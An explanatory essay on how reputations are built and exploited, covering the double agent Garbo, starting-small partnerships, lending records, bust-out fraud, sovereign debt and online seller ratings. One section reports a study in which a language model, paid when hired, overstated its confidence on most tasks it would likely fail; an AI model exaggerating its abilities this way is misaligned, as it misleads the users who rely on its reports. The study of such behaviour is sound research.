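MI5 used the same method for D-Day, the Allied landing in Normandy on 6 June 1944. It arranged for Garbo to send an urgent message at three o'clock that morning, saying that troops were about to leave for France. Thames & Hudson's *GARBO* (2026), an extract from a book by Mark Dunton of The National Archives, explains that the British timed the warning so that it would make no military difference. The German radio operator was not on the air to receive it. When German intelligence realised what it had missed,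 it trusted Garbo even more.

Garbo told his most important lie on 9 June, when he reported that the Normandy landing was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. The day before, the German high command had authorised moving an armoured division and the Fifteenth Army to Normandy. According to Thames & Hudson, Garbo's report reached Hitler and the Germans halted these units. MI5 says the Germans still had two armoured and 19 infantry divisions waiting near Calais in July and August.

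It is hard to say how much of this was due to Garbo. MI5 is describing its own success, and Hitler already thought Calais was the most likely place for a landing. Other double agents supported the same story, as did a fictitious army group in south-east England. The message probably strengthened a belief the Germans already held.

Garbo's useful-looking truths followed by one enormous lie fit Sobel's model well, but the way he earned trust does not. In the model, a true report harms the enemy as much as it helps the receiver. MI5 found true reports for him to send that did the Allies almost no harm, because they arrived too late to use. A double agent could send the letter about the convoy as easily as a loyal spy could, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it should hardly have changed the Germans' opinion of Garbo. They gave him credit for being accurate without asking whether his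 accuracy had ever harmed the Allies.

The Germans were also bad at checking Pujol's reports. The first ones were full of errors, including a claim that men in Glasgow "would do anything for a litre of wine", and his handlers didn't notice. They missed later signs of deception as well. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes the writer Joshua Levine, who calculates that the message of 9 June took two hours and two minutes to send. Staying on the air that long was dangerous for any agent, and a real spy would have been much less likely to risk it.

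The lie didn't destroy Garbo's reputation either, although Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that exploitation typically ends trust for good in models of this kind. On 29 July, seven weeks after the message, the Germans told Garbo that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross. One likely reason is that he had reported what the Allies intended to do, so when no attack came at Calais, the Germans could suppose that the Allies had changed their plans. Investors may similarly take a market guru's lie for an honest error.

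The enemy in the model can calculate how much the receiver trusts it, but the British had to find out how much the Germans trusted Garbo. The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* describes a German message that passed Garbo's report on to the high command. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park deciphered the message, so the Allies knew that the lie had worked.

### AI agents that report their own confidence

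*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) applies reputation theory to AI systems that tell a user how confident they are of completing a task. It does not study the firms that build these systems. In its two-period model, an AI agent earns a fee whenever the user hands it a task, even if it then fails. The user doesn't know how able the agent is, or whether it is honest or will say whatever brings in the most fees.

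Honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium in this game. If the user believed that all reports were honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, and an agent could exaggerate its confidence without harming its reputation. Unlike Sobel's receiver, who can tell afterwards whether a report was a lie, this user sees only whether the task succeeded. An agent that cares only about fees always claims high confidence when its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, however much it values future work.

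Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role. They told it how likely it was to succeed at each task, and it still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail, which is less than the theory predicts. In situations where the only equilibrium was to exaggerate every time, the model did so 72% of the time. It underestimated both how readily the user would hire it and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

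The experiment tested one model against a simulated user and rewarded it for being hired, so the 56% is not an estimate of how often AI systems exaggerate in ordinary use. The effect also appeared on real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances. It was overconfident by about 10 percentage points when asked directly, and the game's incentives raised this to 19.

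## Partners who start small and raise the stakes

Sobel's receiver has to take the issues in the order they arise, so an enemy can wait for the biggest one. But in many partnerships, the side that is unsure of its partner can choose how much to risk at each step. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) studies firms that give an unfamiliar supplier in a developing country a trial order before a large one, mainly to find out whether it can do the work. Starting small may also reveal whether a partner is honest. A research summary on Grantome gives the example of arms treaties, which countries usually agree to in phases because a single huge agreement would be disastrous for a country that complied while the other cheated.

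Joel Watson developed the theory in *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999) and *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002). Two people begin a partnership, and neither knows whether the other is a good partner, who gains from lasting cooperation, or a bad one, who will betray sooner or later. They agree on how the stakes will change over time, and each separately decides whether to keep cooperating or betray the other. The partners generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. The model is the strongest theoretical case that small promises can be informative, because the partners can choose stakes that lead a bad partner to break an early promise.

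### Two ways to build up to a full-size order

In an example with doubt on one side only, an importer wants to buy goods worth 100 every month from a new supplier and has to pay in advance. It gains 20% of the value of every order that arrives and loses the whole payment if the supplier keeps the money. Half of new suppliers are committed and always deliver. The rest are opportunists that only break even on honest deliveries and are so short of cash that they value next month's money at half of this month's. The importer never orders again from a supplier that has cheated it.

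| Plan | Orders | Value today of cheating on order 1, 2 or 3 | Order on which an opportunist cheats | Importer's average gain over ten orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise | 36, 60, then 100 | 36, 30, 25 | 1 | 72 |
| Fast rise | 10, 30, then 100 | 10, 15, 25 | 3 | 38 |
| No trial | 100 from the start | 100, 50, 25 | 1 | 50 |

If orders rise slowly, an opportunist can take 36 now or wait a month for 60, which is worth only 30 to it today, so it takes the 36. If orders rise fast, it can take only 10 now, while the third order, of 100, is worth 25 to it today, so it delivers twice and then keeps the 100. The importer does worse with the fast schedule than with no trial, since it loses nearly as much to opportunists and buys less from honest suppliers in the first two months.

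When the stakes rise slowly, a single delivery proves that the supplier is committed, but when they rise fast, the probability that it is committed is still at its initial 50% after two deliveries. An outsider who knew only that a supplier had delivered its first two orders could not tell whether the stakes had risen slowly or fast.

### How fast the stakes can rise

For each unit at stake, let b be what an opportunist gains by cheating and c what it gains by being honest. As before, δ is the weight it puts on the next step. If the stake is s now and s′ at the next step, cheating now brings bs, while being honest now and cheating next time brings cs + δbs′. So it prefers to cheat now if

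s/s′ > δb/(b − c).

In the example, b is 1, c is 0 and δ is 0.5, so an opportunist leaves if the current order is more than half as large as the next. Each trial order is 60% of the next in the slow rise, which is above that threshold, and about a third of the next in the fast rise, which is below it.

The importer would like a very small first order, because that is the amount an opportunist will take. But if each order has to be less than double the one before, starting smaller means taking more orders to reach 100. The importer could order 5, then 8, 14, 26, 51 and 100. When half of suppliers are opportunists, this longer sequence is too cautious, earning 58 on average over ten orders compared with 72 for the three-step version. When 95% are opportunists, the three-step version loses 25 on average, while the longer one still gains about 1.

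An opportunist that earns something from honest work is harder to drive out. If it makes 10% on each delivery, it will leave only if the next order is less than 1.8 times the current one. If it makes 50%, no series of rising orders will make it leave, because even at a constant stake its future profits are worth as much as what it could gain by cheating now. Starting small therefore runs into the limit on trust described in the first section, and can expose only opportunists that would cheat even if the stakes stayed constant.

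### Partners who can change the plan

In Watson's models, each side doubts the other, and the risk of being betrayed first gives a bad partner another reason to betray early. If the opportunist in the example saw a 20% chance of being betrayed before the next step, it would wait only for an order at least 2.5 times as large, rather than twice as large.

*Starting Small and Commitment* examines the best outcomes the partners could reach if they could bind themselves to a plan. Under such a plan, the types separate quickly, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. The longer climb in the example suggests why. Each extra step cuts the first loss by almost half but delays full-size business by only one month, so partners who care enough about the future can always make the first risk small enough to be worth taking.

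The plan is hard to keep to, however. Once the first order of 36 arrives, the importer knows that the supplier is committed, and both would like to go straight to 100. But an opportunist that foresees this will deliver the first order, because cheating on 100 next month is worth 50 today, more than the 36 it could take now. The slow rise therefore works only if the importer sticks to it even after the first delivery seems to have shown that the supplier is committed.

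*Starting small and renegotiation* deals with partners who can revise their plans. They still start small, but good and bad partners take longer to tell apart. In an unpublished draft, *Screening for Mr. Good Bob*, David Kreps (2018) suggests that this can happen because some bad partners must behave well at the first step, just often enough to keep the other side suspicious and the next stake small. Each kept promise then raises trust a little but doesn't prove that the partner is good. Most real partners can change their plans, so they should expect to learn about each other at this slower pace.

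An importer with many suppliers may still be able to commit to a schedule for raising the stakes. Kreps points out that someone who deals with many partners over the years has a reputation to protect, in this case a reputation for never raising the stakes early.

### Partners who want to do harm

Kreps's draft is mainly about a woman, Alice, who must decide how far to trust a man, Bob. Some Bobs would simply prefer not to deal with her, and she can get rid of them by asking whether they want the job. A harmful Bob says yes. Like Sobel's enemy, he dislikes treating her well and does so only to get a chance to betray her. For each unit at stake he loses 1 by treating her well and gains B by betraying her, so he prefers to betray her now if

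s/s′ > δB/(B + 1).

Watson's models have only one type of harmful partner. Kreps allows for several, and finds that the more a harmful Bob gains from betrayal, the longer he will behave well first. If δ is 0.9, a Bob with a B of 3 will wait for the next step only if the stakes are about to rise by at least 48%, while a Bob with a B of 25 needs a rise of only 16%. So the Bobs who remain after a few steps are a mixture of good ones and those with the most to gain from betrayal.

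In one of Kreps's numerical examples, Alice gains 1 per period at full stakes if Bob treats her well, and loses 7 if he betrays her. Half of Bobs are good. Among the harmful ones, 70% have a B of 3 and 30% a B of 25. Her best plan works out as follows:

| Step | Stakes, as a share of the full amount | Chance that Bob is good, before the step | Who betrays her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% | Bobs with a B of 3 |
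| 2 | 44% | 77% | nobody |
| 3 | 65% | 77% | nobody |
| 4 | 75% | 77% | nobody |
| 5 | 87% | 77% | nobody |
| 6 | 100% | 77% | Bobs with a B of 25 |
| 7 onwards | 100% | 100% | nobody |

Alice learns a lot from the first step and nothing from the next four, although the stakes nearly double between the second step and the fifth. Nearly a quarter of the Bobs who keep their first five promises betray her at the sixth step.

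This is still her best plan, worth 3.1 to her compared with 1.5 if she had started at full stakes. She accepts the late betrayal because those Bobs treat her well for five periods first. Kreps shows that Alice wants a harmful Bob to wait when he gains more from betrayal than she loses, and to leave at once when she loses more than he gains. If all harmful Bobs are alike, she does worst when the gain and the loss are equal, because he is then too patient to drive out easily but not patient enough to be much use to her while he waits.

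Other Bobs profit from treating Alice well but would gain more in the short run by betraying her, like the opportunists in most of the earlier models. Kreps proves that these opportunists never betray her before the harmful Bobs do. If they value the future enough to stay honest at constant stakes, they never betray her as long as the stakes don't fall. Early steps can therefore remove the harmful Bobs while revealing nothing about the opportunists.

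These results depend on Alice knowing how much each sort of Bob stands to gain, because a path of stakes that drives out one sort lets another wait. They also assume that every gain and loss grows in proportion to the stakes, which Kreps acknowledges is a strong assumption. If Bob's loss from behaving well grew more slowly than his gain from betrayal, waiting would be more attractive than the formula implies.

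### Do people choose to start small?

In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) let students in Wisconsin set the stakes themselves. Each pair played a prisoner's dilemma twice. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. Before playing, both students proposed how to divide ten tokens per player between the two stages, and the computer picked one proposal. In each stage, a player could keep that stage's tokens or give the partner three times as many. Students changed partners after each two-stage round. Two sessions of 22 students lasted 20 rounds, and a third lasted 40.

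Theory predicts that the first stage should be smaller than the second, but not too small. A player who cooperates in the first stage gives up that stage's tokens. If this persuades the partner to cooperate in the second stage, a selfish player gains three times the second stage's tokens. When the tokens are divided 1 and 9, the player gives up 1 for a chance of 27, so pretending to be cooperative is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the partner's cooperation by just 4 percentage points. When they are divided 4 and 6, it has to raise the chance by 22 points. Cooperation in a tiny first stage therefore reveals little about a player, because almost anyone would be willing to give up so few tokens.

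Pairs earned the most when the first stage had a little over a third of the tokens. Andreoni and Samuelson had found a similar result in an earlier experiment, where a computer randomly divided the tokens between the stages. The students took time to learn this. In the shorter sessions, only 36% of them usually proposed a smaller first stage in the first six rounds, but 54% did in the last six. In the longer session, the share rose from 45% to 64%.

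Pairs also earned more when players could choose the stakes. In the last ten rounds of the shorter sessions, they earned about 27 tokens, 10% more than pairs in the earlier experiment with random stakes. But a pair could earn 20 tokens without ever cooperating and 60 by always cooperating, so they missed most of the possible gain. When the division was close to the best one, pairs tended to earn more if a player had chosen it than if the computer had. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a sensible proposal reassures the partner, though not all of their statistical tests support this.

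### When betrayal comes, and when testing is worth the cost

In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) ran a longer game with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. In each round an investor chose no, low, medium or high trust, and her partner then either returned the trust or defaulted. One partner in eight was a computer that always returned it. After each round the game had a 75% chance of continuing, and the partner's payoffs shrank by a third, so he should have valued the next round half as much as the current one.

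| Investor's choice | Partner's payoff for returning trust | Partner's payoff for defaulting |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 22 | 42 |
| Medium trust | 36 | 72 |
| High trust | 42 | 80 |

A partner whom the investor doesn't trust gets 15. If a selfish partner receives low trust and expects medium trust next, defaulting now brings him 42 plus half of 15, or 49.5 over the two rounds. Returning the trust and then defaulting brings 22 plus half of 72, or 58, so he waits. If he receives medium trust and expects high trust next, defaulting now brings 79.5 and waiting brings 76. He therefore defaults at medium trust and never reaches high trust.

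The students behaved roughly like this. In the four versions of the game, between 54% and 69% of investors opened with low trust. In the standard version, human partners returned low trust in the first round 59% of the time, medium trust 29% and high trust 24%. Many said afterwards that they had copied the computer at low trust in the hope of getting more later. An investor who saw a partner return low trust could raise her estimate of the chance that he was the computer from 12.5% to only 19%, compared with 38% if he returned high trust.

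Investors who started with low trust and built up earned more than those who took any other common approach, and those who started with high trust earned least. But Kartal and colleagues also ran versions in which investors had to choose between high trust and none. With the standard payoffs, pairs achieved 46% of the possible joint gain in this all-or-nothing game and 33% in the gradual one, because investors used rounds to test their partners when many would otherwise have risked high trust. Pairs did better in the gradual game only when three partners in eight were computers that always defaulted and investors had less to gain from trust. They then achieved 13% of the possible gain, compared with 1% in the all-or-nothing game. In the other two comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant.

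Human partners also tended to return high trust less often when investors could test them. Kartal and colleagues think partners may take testing as a sign that the investor expects them to default, or that it may make them think harder about what they could gain by defaulting. If so, starting small reveals which partners are dishonest, but it also makes some partners less honest.

### A much larger order

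The importer's trial orders expose an opportunist only if they tempt it to cheat, so a more patient opportunist can pass them all. Suppose it earns 20% on honest deliveries and values next month's money at 90% of this month's. It delivers the orders of 36 and 60, then keeps delivering orders of 100 for years, because the profit from future orders is worth 180 to it and cheating would gain it only 80.

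The importer then places a single order for 300, after which its orders will go back to 100. Cheating on this order gains the supplier 240, so it keeps the money. A trial order of 200 would not have exposed the supplier, because it delivers any single order up to 225. To find out what the supplier would do with an order of 300, the importer would have had to risk more than 225 on one order, no matter how many years the supplier had delivered orders of 100.

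## Borrowers with good repayment records and growing credit lines

The importer knows whether each order arrived, but a lender often knows less, because a repaid loan looks the same whether the borrower invested the money prudently or gambled with it and won. Diamond (1989), in *Reputation Acquisition in Debt Markets*, shows that this can lead some opportunists to take their worst risks at the start of their careers and become careful later.

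### Safe borrowers, risky borrowers and choosers

In Diamond's model, borrowers take out a loan of the same size every year. Safe borrowers have only a safe project, which always earns enough to repay the loan. Risky borrowers have only a risky project, which earns more if it succeeds but leaves them with nothing if it fails. A third group, the choosers, can pick either project each year. Safe borrowers correspond to the committed type and choosers to the opportunists. Risky borrowers have no counterpart in the chain-store game, since they break promises without ever deciding to. Lenders know how common each kind of borrower is, but they know only whether an individual borrower has ever defaulted.

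Suppose each loan is 100 and lenders need back 110 on average. The safe project returns 120. The risky one returns 135 with 80% probability and nothing otherwise, so it returns 108 on average and no lender would knowingly fund it. Safe borrowers make up 60% of the market and risky ones 40%, with too few choosers to affect the interest rate.

In the first year, 92% of loans are repaid, so lenders have to charge 110/0.92, or 119.6. A fifth of the risky borrowers default, and nobody lends to them again, because only risky borrowers default. The remaining borrowers are slightly safer on average, so lenders charge them 118.2 in the second year. After ten years, risky borrowers make up only 7% of those with clean records, and the repayment has fallen to 111.5.

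A chooser has to weigh this year's gamble against her future credit. Let R be the repayment she owes and V the value to her, at the end of the year, of still having a clean record. The risky project earns her 12 less on average. But one time in five it fails, and then she avoids paying R and loses V. She is better off with the safe project if 0.2(R − V) is at most 12, or

V ≥ R − 60.

In general, the condition is R − V ≤ (G − πB)/(1 − π), where G is the return on the safe project, B is the return on the risky one if it succeeds, and π is the probability that it does. If the chooser values next year's money at 88% of this year's and expects to go on borrowing for a long time, she decides as follows:

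| Year | Risky borrowers, as a share of clean records | Repayment on a loan of 100 | Value of keeping a clean record | Value needed for her to play safe | Chooser's project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 119.6 | 47.7 | 59.6 | risky |
| 2 | 35% | 118.2 | 51.0 | 58.2 | risky |
| 3 | 30% | 117.0 | 54.4 | 57.0 | risky |
| 4 | 25% | 115.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | safe |
| 5 | 21% | 114.9 | 60.5 | 54.9 | safe |
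| 10 | 8% | 111.8 | 68.8 | 51.8 | safe |

A borrower who can choose between a safe project and a risky one takes the risky one for the first three years, because a clean record isn't worth much yet. Even with one, she will pay high interest for years, since lenders can't tell her from the risky borrowers. About half of these choosers get through the three years without a default. By then the interest rate has fallen enough for them to switch to the safe project, and they stay with it until they near the end of their borrowing.

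In the model, a borrower who can choose her project still defects late if she knows when her last loan will be. Even with a long record of repayment, she goes back to the risky project for her final six loans.

### Why the bad conduct comes first

Diamond traces the difference from the chain-store game to two assumptions. The first is that lenders don't observe which project a borrower chooses, so a chooser who takes the risky project and succeeds keeps her clean record. In the chain-store game and in Camerer and Weigelt's lending experiment, others see every breach, so a single one ends an opportunist's reputation. If Diamond's lenders could see which project a chooser picked, one risky choice would expose her, and she would have to choose the safe project from the first year or give up on a reputation.

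The second assumption is that there are many risky borrowers. If there were hardly any, lenders would charge about 110 from the start. A clean record would then be worth 73 to the chooser, well above the 50 she needs, and she would choose the safe project at once. In the example, she does so even when risky borrowers are a quarter of the market rather than 40%. If they are more than about 42%, lenders would have to charge more than the safe project earns, and nobody could borrow.

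Only the early years of a clean record help to tell choosers from safe borrowers. Three repaid loans have a likelihood ratio of about 2, because a safe borrower always repays all three and a chooser does so about half the time. The next thirty have a likelihood ratio of 1. They also give little evidence of what a chooser would do with more money. Diamond keeps every loan the same size. If we extend the example to allow a larger loan, an established chooser who pays 110 on each 100 borrowed will play safe on a single loan of up to about 147 and gamble with anything larger.

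Diamond suggests that new firms should borrow from banks, which can monitor how they use the money, and that firms with long records can borrow directly from the market. Before the Civil War, American banks issued their own paper money. *Reputation Formation in Early Bank Debt Markets* (journal version 1996) found that the notes of new banks traded at an extra discount, which shrank for the banks that survived. This supports one part of the theory, that lenders learn from a record of repayment, but it doesn't show that the banks became more careful as their records grew.

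Cheaper loans don't always improve conduct either. Asano (2016), in *Reputation acquisition in imperfect financial markets*, adds limits on how much of their returns borrowers can pledge to lenders. In that version, reputation stops disciplining borrowers as they become able to pledge more and interest rates fall.

### Bust-out fraud

Credit card lenders usually start a new customer on a low limit and raise it as the customer repays. In bust-out fraud, the fraudster borrows small amounts and repays them on time to get higher limits and more accounts, then spends all the available credit and disappears.

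The fraudster often does this under an invented identity, which may combine a made-up name with someone else's real Social Security number. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) reports that building the credit record can take months or years. It cites industry estimates that fraud with such identities cost American lenders $6 billion in 2016, about 20% of their credit losses, or an average of $15,000 per case. These figures cover all fraud with invented identities, not just bust-outs, and the Federal Reserve warns that experts disagree about how to define and detect it. A lender may easily record a vanished fraudster as an ordinary customer who couldn't pay.

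In *Eighteen People Charged in International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* (2013), the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, alleged that a ring had invented 7,000 identities and stolen at least $200 million. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Credit card con artists steal over $200 million*, the ring improved the fake cardholders' credit scores and obtained more than 25,000 cards. The alleged theft averages about $8,000 a card.

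A fraudulent borrower decides when to default by the same rule as the importer's suppliers, who wait if the next order is enough larger than the current one. Suppose a lender reviews a customer's limit every six months and raises it from $1,000 to $2,000, $5,000, $10,000, $15,000 and then $16,000. A fraudster who values a dollar six months from now at 80 cents today will wait whenever the next limit is more than 1.25 times the current one. He therefore repays until his limit is $15,000 and then takes it all, because $16,000 in six months is worth only $12,800 to him today. He leaves because the limit's growth has slowed, and a lender who had kept raising it quickly would have lost more.

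Until then, he repays as reliably as an honest customer. As with the importer's trial orders, the lender could expose him early only by raising limits more slowly, which would also mean less credit for its good customers.

Unlike this fraudster, Diamond's chooser has only one name to protect. If she could default and come back as a new customer at the same interest rates, a default would cost her at most about 32, the extra interest she would pay while building a new record. She plays safe only if she has at least 50 to lose, so she would gamble every year. The threat of losing future credit works only if lenders can recognise past defaulters.

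### Fingerprinting farmers in Malawi

In rural Malawi, many borrowers had no reliable identity document, so a defaulter could apply for another loan under a different name. The Malawi Rural Finance Corporation, a state-owned lender, relied on its loan officers to remember borrowers. But the officers in the study area had typically been at their branch for only two years, and each issued about 100 loans in the study alone.

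Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, ran an experiment with 214 clubs of farmers who wanted loans to grow paprika. They told every club that defaulters would lose access to credit and that good borrowers could get larger loans later. In a randomly chosen half of the clubs, they also fingerprinted each farmer and showed how a computer could identify a club member from the print. All the farmers heard the same threat, but those with fingerprints on file had more reason to believe it. Of the 3,206 farmers, 1,147 took out a loan, worth $117 on average.

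Giné and colleagues used the farmers' characteristics before the loan, such as age and attitude to risk, to predict who was likely to default. Among the riskiest fifth of borrowers, those without fingerprints on file repaid 66.7% of what they owed, and those with fingerprints repaid 92.2%. Fingerprinting made no difference to repayment among farmers with a low risk of default.

Before repayment was due, the riskier farmers who gave fingerprints also put more of the borrowed seed and fertiliser into the paprika, which the lender could claim when it was sold, and less into other crops. Fingerprinted farmers chose smaller loans. Giné and colleagues estimate that the benefits of fingerprinting were 2.34 times the cost.

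This is strong evidence that some people repay because they want to borrow again. The experiment also shows how a better incentive can make a record harder to interpret. Borrowers in the study repaid 89% of what they owed overall. Without fingerprinting, the riskiest farmers repaid a far smaller share, so a default was a useful sign of how risky a borrower was. With fingerprinting, they repaid a slightly larger share than average, and a lender who looked only at repayment could not have identified them.

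### Promising cheaper loans in South Africa

The farmers knew about the fingerprinting before they decided whether and how much to borrow, so some of the improvement may have come from a change in who took which loan. Karlan and Zinman avoided this problem in *Observing Unobservables* (2009) by telling borrowers about a reward only after they had signed.

Researchers worked with a South African lender that made small loans at about 200% a year, usually for four months. In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former customers with good repayment records and offered them loans at randomly chosen interest rates, and 4,348 of them borrowed. After the paperwork was finished, the branch manager told a randomly chosen 47% of these borrowers that they would get the same low rate on any further loans for a year, provided they stayed in good standing. The discount averaged 3.5 percentage points a month.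 The promise was valuable because more than half of the lender's customers normally borrowed again within a year.

| Measure of default | Average for all borrowers | Change among borrowers promised the low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of debt past due in an average month | 9% | −1.9 points |
| Share of months in arrears | 22% | −2.8 points |
| Loans in collection, usually after three months of missed payments | 12% | −2.5 points |

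By these measures, the promise cut default by 13% to 21% of the average. Larger future discounts worked better, with each additional percentage point off the monthly rate reducing default by about 4%. A lower rate on the current loan had a much weaker effect, and most estimates of it were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The promise added to the lender's usual rewards and penalties, which included larger loans for good customers and court summonses for bad ones. Its effect therefore measures only part of what a reputation was worth to these borrowers. The data also can't distinguish people who chose not to repay from people who took less care to make sure they could.

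Every borrower in this experiment had a good record with the same lender, and about one new loan in eight still ended up in collection. Some of those borrowers probably had bad luck. But for others, repayment depended on a promise they heard a few minutes after signing, so their earlier repayments can't have shown that they would repay no matter what. Neither experiment tested what happens when a borrower with a long record gets an unusually large loan.

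### Why a country might default and save

If a government refuses to repay its foreign creditors, they can seize very little. Economists used to explain that governments repay because they want to keep borrowing. Bulow and Rogoff (1988; journal version 1989), in *Sovereign Debt*, argue that this motive can't be enough, because a country that has defaulted can still save.

Suppose a country owes 100, which is the most that lenders will ever let it owe, and the interest rate is 5%. This is a good year, and the country is due to pay 5 in interest and 40 of the debt itself, or 45 in total. Next year will be bad, and it plans to borrow up to the limit again. It would then borrow 40 and pay 3 in interest on the remaining 60, which would leave it with 37.

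The country could instead default today, put 40 into a foreign bank and spend the other 5. Next year its savings will have grown to 42, and it can withdraw all of it rather than borrow 37. It is 5 better off in both years. It can repeat this forever by saving in each good year what it would have used to reduce its debt. Its gain of 5 every year is the interest on the 100 it no longer owes.

Real countries can't predict bad years like this, but Bulow and Rogoff show that the argument still holds if a country can buy insurance abroad and pay for it in advance. The country can spend the money it would have sent to its creditors on insurance that protects it at least as well as the loans did. Lenders who understand this will not let the debt reach 100. But the same reasoning applies to any lower limit, so they lend nothing.

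The country escapes by saving money from one year to the next, which borrowers in Diamond's model can't do. A borrower there who loses her credit therefore loses her livelihood. If the chooser could save her profit of 10 a year, she would eventually be able to pay for her own projects, and the threat of losing credit would matter less and less to her.

Since countries do borrow, Bulow and Rogoff conclude that other penalties must support the loans. Creditors can use courts in their own countries to seize a defaulter's foreign assets or obstruct its trade, and the most a country can borrow depends on how much these penalties would hurt it. They cite historical studies in which access to credit depended on a country's trade and income but apparently not on its repayment record. They admit that their proof doesn't cover a country that knows things about its own economy that investors don't,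 though they expect the same reasoning to apply. The proof also assumes that creditors can't seize the defaulter's savings, but in practice they often can.

### When a default damages other relationships

Bulow and Rogoff allow that a default might hurt a country outside the loan market, for example by setting off a trade war. Kehoe and Cole (1996) take up this possibility in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships* and work out when reputation could support debt after all. A government that can save abroad may not need its lenders, but it deals with many other people who have to trust it.

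Suppose foreign companies have built factories in the country because the government promised not to seize them, and their presence is worth 8 a year to the country. Defaulting on a debt of 100 would save the country 5 a year in interest. If the companies would leave after a default, the country is better off repaying. If their presence is worth only 3 a year, the country will default on a debt of 100, but lenders can still safely let it owe up to 60, which costs 3 a year in interest.

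The companies may not leave after the default, however. They have a reason to leave if they had thought the government was the committed type, because the default shows that it isn't. But if they always thought it was an opportunist that spares their factories because the taxes are worth more than the buildings, they may learn nothing new about their own position from the default, and can stay. A default after a war or a famine might not alarm them either, if even a committed government would have been unable to pay.

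A government that would lose 8 a year by defaulting will service any debt of less than 160, whether it is committed to repaying or an opportunist. Companies therefore can't tell which type it is from decades of interest payments on a debt of 100.

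## Online sellers who build ratings and then take the money

Governments default too rarely for researchers to learn much from counting defaults. Online marketplaces, by contrast, record millions of sales, often with the buyer's rating of each one, so researchers can estimate how often sellers cheat and whether they do it shortly before they stop selling.

### How to earn a good rating cheaply

On a site such as eBay, a buyer pays a stranger before the goods arrive. The buyer can later rate the sale as positive, neutral or negative, and the site shows the seller's totals to everyone. A seller who sends nothing can expect a bad rating and fewer future sales. The same threat of lost sales keeps firms honest in Klein and Leffler's model.

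Simple totals of ratings give a $5 sale as much weight as a $600 one. Suppose a seller ships 200 phone cables at $5 each, loses $1 on every cable and gets 200 positive ratings. He then offers 20 laptops at $600 each and ships none of them. Buyers may wait two weeks before they complain, and by then he may have sold all 20. After the first complaint, his ratings are still 99.5% positive. If he sells all the laptops, he collects $12,000 after spending $200 on his reputation.

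The seller's 200 ratings for cables could not have exposed him, because an honest seller would have shipped the cables too. The ratings were equally likely whether he was honest or planning to take the money later, so their likelihood ratio is 1.

A trader on eBay could also earn good feedback as a buyer, by paying promptly for cheap goods, without shipping anything. In a 2004 version of their study of eBay, Cabral and Hortaçsu call this "buying a reputation". In their model the better sellers have more to gain from it, so a record built on purchases isn't in itself a sign of fraud. On darknet markets, where most of the trade is in illegal drugs, new sellers give away free samples to get their first ratings, according to the magazine Nautilus.

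### Complaints and departures on eBay

Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, used feedback histories to follow individual eBay sellers over time. The sellers dealt in a few products, including IBM laptops, collectible coins and a Beanie Baby toy. Only 0.3% of sales received a negative rating, and 0.4% a neutral one.

A seller's sales grew by an average of 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week after it. If those rates lasted for ten weeks, a seller who started with 100 sales a week would be making 163 a week without the negative rating and 43 with it. Later negative ratings did much less damage, but they came 25% faster than the first.

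Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave eBay. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. We would expect this if sellers who had decided to quit stopped bothering to ship, or took a last round of payments and disappeared. But the same pattern would appear if sellers fell ill or ran out of stock, let customers down and then closed because of the complaints.

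The finding about worse reputations fits the theory of cashing in poorly, because the theory predicts that sellers with excellent records will suddenly turn bad. The model in the 2004 version describes a slower decline. After a first bad rating, a seller has less reputation left to protect, so he makes less effort and gets more complaints.

The goods sellers offered in their final weeks would help distinguish these explanations. A seller cashing in would probably list more expensive items than before, like the cable seller with his laptops, while a seller in difficulty would have no particular reason to. Averages across all departing sellers can't separate the two explanations or show how many sellers planned to cheat, and that number may be small. Even if complaints were five times as common as usual in a seller's last weeks, only 1.5% of those sales would draw one.

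### Drug sellers who mostly deliver

Darknet markets are websites reachable only with software, such as Tor, that hides who and where users are. Customers usually pay in Bitcoin. A buyer whose drugs never arrive can't go to court, and a seller can come back under another name, so we might expect fraud to be very common.

Sellers who built ratings and then took the money were uncommon in the data that Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin used in *The economic functioning of online drugs markets* (2019). The data cover more than 1.5 million drug sales. The researchers collected listings and ratings from four large markets and added another researcher's data on Silk Road, which opened in 2011 and was the first large online drug market.

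| Market | Rated drug sales | Negative ratings | How the market ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | 145,000 | 1.2% | Police closed it in 2013 |
| Silk Road 2.0 | 190,000 | 1.9% | Police closed it in 2014 |
| Agora | 551,000 | 2.6% | The operators closed it in 2015 and let users withdraw their money first |
| Evolution | 254,000 | 1.3% | The operators took the users' money in 2015 |
| Nucleus | 315,000 | 2.9% | The operators took the users' money in 2016 |

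Buyers complained more often than on eBay, but still rarely. Bhaskar and colleagues sorted the comments on 32,574 negative ratings from the four later markets. About 60% concerned delivery problems, 29% scams and 7% the quality of the drugs. Scam complaints therefore came from about 0.7% of all rated sales. Even if every delivery problem was a theft, the figure would be only about 2.2%.

These rates put a rough limit on how many sellers can have finished by taking customers' money and disappearing. Suppose a seller delivers 200 orders, about the average number of rated sales per seller on these markets, then takes payment for 20 more and vanishes. If all sellers did this and every victim left a rating, about 9% of ratings would be complaints about scams. A rate of 0.7% would mean about one seller in 13 did it, or about one in four if the delivery problems were thefts too. Most sellers with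 good records must therefore have kept delivering, or cheated too few people to affect the totals. The estimate would be too low if many victims never left a rating.

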